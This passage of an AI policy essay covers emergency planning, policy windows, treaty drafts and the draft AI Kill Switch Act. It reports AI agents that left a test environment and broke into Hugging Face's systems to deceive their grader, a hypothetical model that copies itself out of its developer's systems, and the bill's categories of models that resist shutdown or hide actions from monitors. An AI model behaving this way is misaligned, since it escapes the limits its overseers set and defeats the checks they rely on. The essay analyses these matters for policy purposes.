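Critics reasonably argue that detailed plans can do harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans built on forecasts are brittle. The people involved may never agree on the forecast, which leads to gridlock, or they may trust it too much and fail when events turn out differently. Britain's influenza plan had the second problem. Ministers could also put too much trust in a detailed AI plan, especially if nobody has tested it.

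The plan may also describe the wrong emergency, because AI incidents do not have clear boundaries. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous that model is, and current company policies have no response for it. Those policies focus on whether to release a model, and say much less about how companies, cloud providers and governments should work together after a failure.

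Plans can also be too sensitive. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a plan's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. In the invented case above, staff who halted a model after every alarm would be wrong more than 98% of the time, and they would probably start ignoring the alarms, an effect the calculation leaves out.

The main reply is that having no plan is also dangerous. Chatham House warns that "complete improvisation" would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and Shamir and colleagues saw officials lose time improvising in the European exercises. A plan also does not have to predict the cause. A page listing the developer's three contacts, the person authorized to order a disconnection and the services that must keep running would help in an attack, an escape or a faulty update.

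Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios. For each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital group expecting to switch to a backup model that the developer plans to shut down at the same time. Access to the filings could be limited to keep them from attackers.

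Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing other people's plans helps. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which a group had to invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others would do. The experiments did not involve AI, and nobody has tried the registry.

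Under the proposal, companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would discourage empty promises, but it would also push companies to halt services after alarms they had good reason to think were false. They might also set their triggers so high that they never had to act. The bond would work better if the trigger required two independent alarms, or if a company could keep its money by quickly showing that an alarm was false.

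Abuse of power is a more serious objection, because better planning does not remove it. Frazier worries that emergency powers over AI will become routine, and an official with a halt order ready may use it against a company that is merely unpopular. But officials without a prepared power may stretch an old law, as critics said of the proposals to use the Defense Production Act, and that law may lack suitable limits. Legislators could set limits in advance. For instance, a halt order might expire after 72 hours unless someone outside the issuing agency renewed it and published the reasons. Under that rule, the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which lasted almost 20 days, would have needed six renewals.

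## Proposals prepared for the political aftermath

Once the immediate danger has passed, legislators will probably choose among proposals written before the emergency, as Congress did in 2001. Policy institutes, advocacy groups, AI companies and members of Congress are preparing such proposals.

### When a law can pass

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a widely used explanation of why a legislature can ignore an idea for years and then adopt it within weeks. People have to recognise a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and politicians have to want to act. These conditions usually develop separately. A policy window opens when an event such as a disaster or an election brings them together, and it closes when attention moves on. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on AI policy by gabsherm, argues that the groups with the most influence on the resulting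 law are those that already have a proposal and know who will listen to it.

American law on reporting cyberattacks seems to fit this account. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up and two members of Congress chaired, published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. According to gabsherm, the law drew heavily on the commission's work.

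The SolarWinds breach may not have been enough on its own to get the law passed. The law came about 15 months after the breach became public, and in the meantime a ransomware attack had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. The government also carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years, far more than one breach can explain. The commission included members of Congress who could keep putting its ideas into bills, and this probably mattered as much as the timing. A written proposal was still useful because it was ready when both attacks happened.

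The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, had a similar start. The posted draft is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced it on 23 July and cited the break-in as a reason to pass it. Some of its language dates back to at least 2025, when a U.S. Senate bill defined a "loss-of-control scenario".

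A proposal had been linked to the problem within days, but the political will to act was missing. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was far from agreement and President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The break-in had not closed a hospital or emptied anyone's bank account, so most voters had little reason to demand a law.

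Kingdon's account explains this delay, but it could also have explained a quick law, because anyone can say afterwards that the political will was or wasn't there. The next few months offer a better test. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and the party takes control of the House in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants the bill passed in the session between the election and the new Congress. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee.

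### Treaties, runbooks and company rehearsals

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding international rules for AI may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want diplomats to draft treaties now. Governments would settle the scope and main duties in advance, then add or drop other parts to suit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce them.

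Their model is an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a full draft years before countries adopted the agreement in Kigali in 2016. This is good evidence that an early draft saves time once governments are willing, but weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster led to the agreement and it took years for governments to support the draft.

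Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on red lines, meaning risks that none of them will accept. Crossing one would trigger a set procedure. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could oblige governments to warn each other. National AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and give advice, would get a formal role in crises and the money for it. Emergency powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts and public reporting to limit their misuse.

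The paper compares three crises to see when reform lasts. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the failures spread, and institutions already existed to write new rules. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. Covid-19 did far more damage than either but produced few binding international commitments. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other.

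Three selected cases can't prove a general rule. An AI emergency that began inside one American or Chinese company could easily resemble Covid-19, with the two governments arguing over whose fault it was, and treaty drafts might then go unused. A safety institute with a crisis role would be useful either way, because its own government could call on it without anyone else's agreement.

Some AI policy advocates think that every organisation in their field should have a runbook, a list of specific tasks it can begin on the first day of a crisis. They have in mind a moment like February 2020, just before Covid-19 took over politics. Each group would pick the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write down whom it would call and what it would propose, and update the list twice a year. It would also identify what it will wish it had done beforehand, such as getting to know the staff of the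 relevant congressional committees, which can't be done in a day.

These advocates expect to predict the crisis incorrectly but prefer an imperfect plan to none. Some people who planned this way reportedly found it very helpful during the smaller political response to the Hugging Face incident. The praise is second-hand, with no account of what they did differently or whether it changed any official's mind. Such a runbook is a plan for influencing policy, so it would not help anyone stop a running model.

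AI companies are preparing for the same moment, mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives told Curi that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the policies that leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. Many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. The companies assume that Democrats would then move fast to shut AI down, but that this would be hard because the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and people have already downloaded open-weight models.

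### The bills before Congress

The draft U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The company operating one must also sell access to it and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off particular users and shut it down entirely. It would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

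- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four can apply before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over California's reporting law. After deciding that an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The company would have to obey, keep the model's weights and records, and tell users how the order affected them. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request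 would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The draft sets no expiry date for orders.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September goes much further and would permanently ban superintelligence. Its definition includes any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass.

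The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is less dramatic but could change more of the existing law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed. Senate bills include a kill switch bill from John Kennedy and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. As of mid-September, none had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

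### What makes a proposal usable

Members of Congress tend to listen to people they already trust, often their own staff, before outside experts. gabsherm therefore advises advocates to write proposals short enough to be the starting point of a negotiation and sound enough to survive technical criticism, and to show them to staff long before a crisis so that staff remember them when the problem becomes urgent. In gabsherm's examples from 2001, 2008 and 2022, the successful proposals came through relationships inside government, so the examples show little about how well the advice would work for an outside group.

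Even a short proposal needs early review. If congressional staff had seen the Treasury's three-page 2008 proposal a month earlier, they could have warned the department about its ban on court review.

By these standards the AI Kill Switch Act is highly usable. It runs to about 15 pages in large type, amends an existing law, and has a sponsor from each party, one of whom is about to join the House leadership. But it might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical break-in apparently would not trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the draft does not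 define "other structured testing", and one of the models involved was unreleased, so it had earned nothing from customers.

The exclusion sensibly protects the department from receiving more reports than it could handle, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and each successful attempt would otherwise count as an incident. The sponsors could keep that protection by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

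### Testing a proposal against a scenario

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a method that can catch such problems early. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes things better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

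The group found a flaw in its own work while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved that programme up their list of real-world priorities.

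The AI Futures Project also applies the method to legal liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their models cause. In its story, an American company has a model that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be dangerous, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must choose between risking loss of control and giving up its lead, and the prospect of a lawsuit barely affects that choice. This result depends on the story, and the project accepts that liability could do much more if the main danger were criminals misusing products that companies sell.

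Real events can also serve as scenarios. The table shows what the AI Kill Switch Act would have required in the Hugging Face incident if the Act had been in force with its rules complete.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the draft act would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff see agents exchanging messages in an unapproved way | Nothing, because the agents are in a test |
| 13 July | Hugging Face removes the intruder | Nothing, because the duty to report falls on the company operating the AI, which does not yet know |
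| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | A report by 4 August, but only if the incident counts |

The sponsors would need to shorten the reporting deadline as well as remove the exclusion for tests. Even if the messages of 27 June had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report them, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems.

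The act would work better if a hosted model with millions of customers started to ignore commands to stop and its developer insisted that this was a harmless bug. The department could order a shutdown, the developer would have to warn the hospitals that use the model, and investigators would have the records afterwards. A shutdown order would still not reach private copies of an open-weight model.

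The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of the method. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, and a busy official has less time for a story than for a list of principles. Writers may also come to believe their story because they have imagined it in such detail. Testing a policy against several short scenarios reduces this last risk, and the group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

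### Objections to using a crisis

Many people will feel uneasy about advocates who draft a bill and then wait for a disaster before promoting it. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that nobody should want a crisis, and they call their own approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules beforehand. That is a fair defence of writing a proposal early, but not of everything advocates might do afterwards. Some suggest publicising the incidents that best support the policies they already want, which would give officials a distorted picture of the risks when they need an accurate one. Publishing a proposal before the crisis is more honest, because anyone can then check whether it fits what happened.

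A crisis can also help bad laws pass as quickly as good ones, because frightened legislators read less carefully and may accept clauses they would normally reject. For example, a popular shutdown power could pass together with a ban on state AI rules, and the ban could cancel reporting duties that were doing some good. Crises don't always produce laws, though. Covid-19 led to little international law, and Congress had passed nothing four months after the Hugging Face incident. This weakens the usual argument for preparing proposals, which is that some law will pass anyway, so it had better be one that people have examined. Legislators could limit the damage from a bad emergency law by giving it an end date, so that they have to vote again once investigators have explained what caused the crisis.

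False alarms are another danger. If advocates declare a major crisis and it fades within a week, officials will be slower to take their next call, and groups that stayed quiet may lose credibility too. Defenders of runbooks reply that fear of embarrassment already makes people act too late. Some groups may be too quick to raise the alarm and others too slow. An organisation could protect itself by writing down in advance which events would make it act, such as an AI system interrupting emergency care in several hospitals, and staying quiet otherwise.

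Those who can pay to prepare also have an advantage. According to gabsherm, the United States has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, while several public bodies that might have given independent advice have shrunk or closed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for instance, ended in the middle of an investigation. Poorer countries were at the same disadvantage after the 2008 financial crisis, when richer ones wrote most of the new financial rules. Companies know things that Congress needs to hear, so it would be better to fund independent advice as well than to exclude them. The need for such advice is a strong argument for giving safety institutes a crisis role and for helping poorer countries build their own expertise.

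The way people describe an event may matter even more than who takes part in the decisions. If legislators see an AI emergency as a security breach, they will probably write rules about containment, passwords and foreign or open-weight models, and may never ask why the model behaved as it did. The Hugging Face agents broke in largely to deceive the system that was grading them. Better security would not change the training that rewarded such behaviour, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not regulate training.

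The security approach wins over people who doubt that AI systems will ever pursue goals of their own, and containment helps whatever the model's motive. But a Congress that has just passed one AI law may not return to the subject for years. The draft act already makes companies preserve a model's weights and records after an emergency order. Its sponsors could also require companies to let independent researchers study this material and report to Congress within, say, six months, so that legislators return to the question of training while they still remember the emergency.
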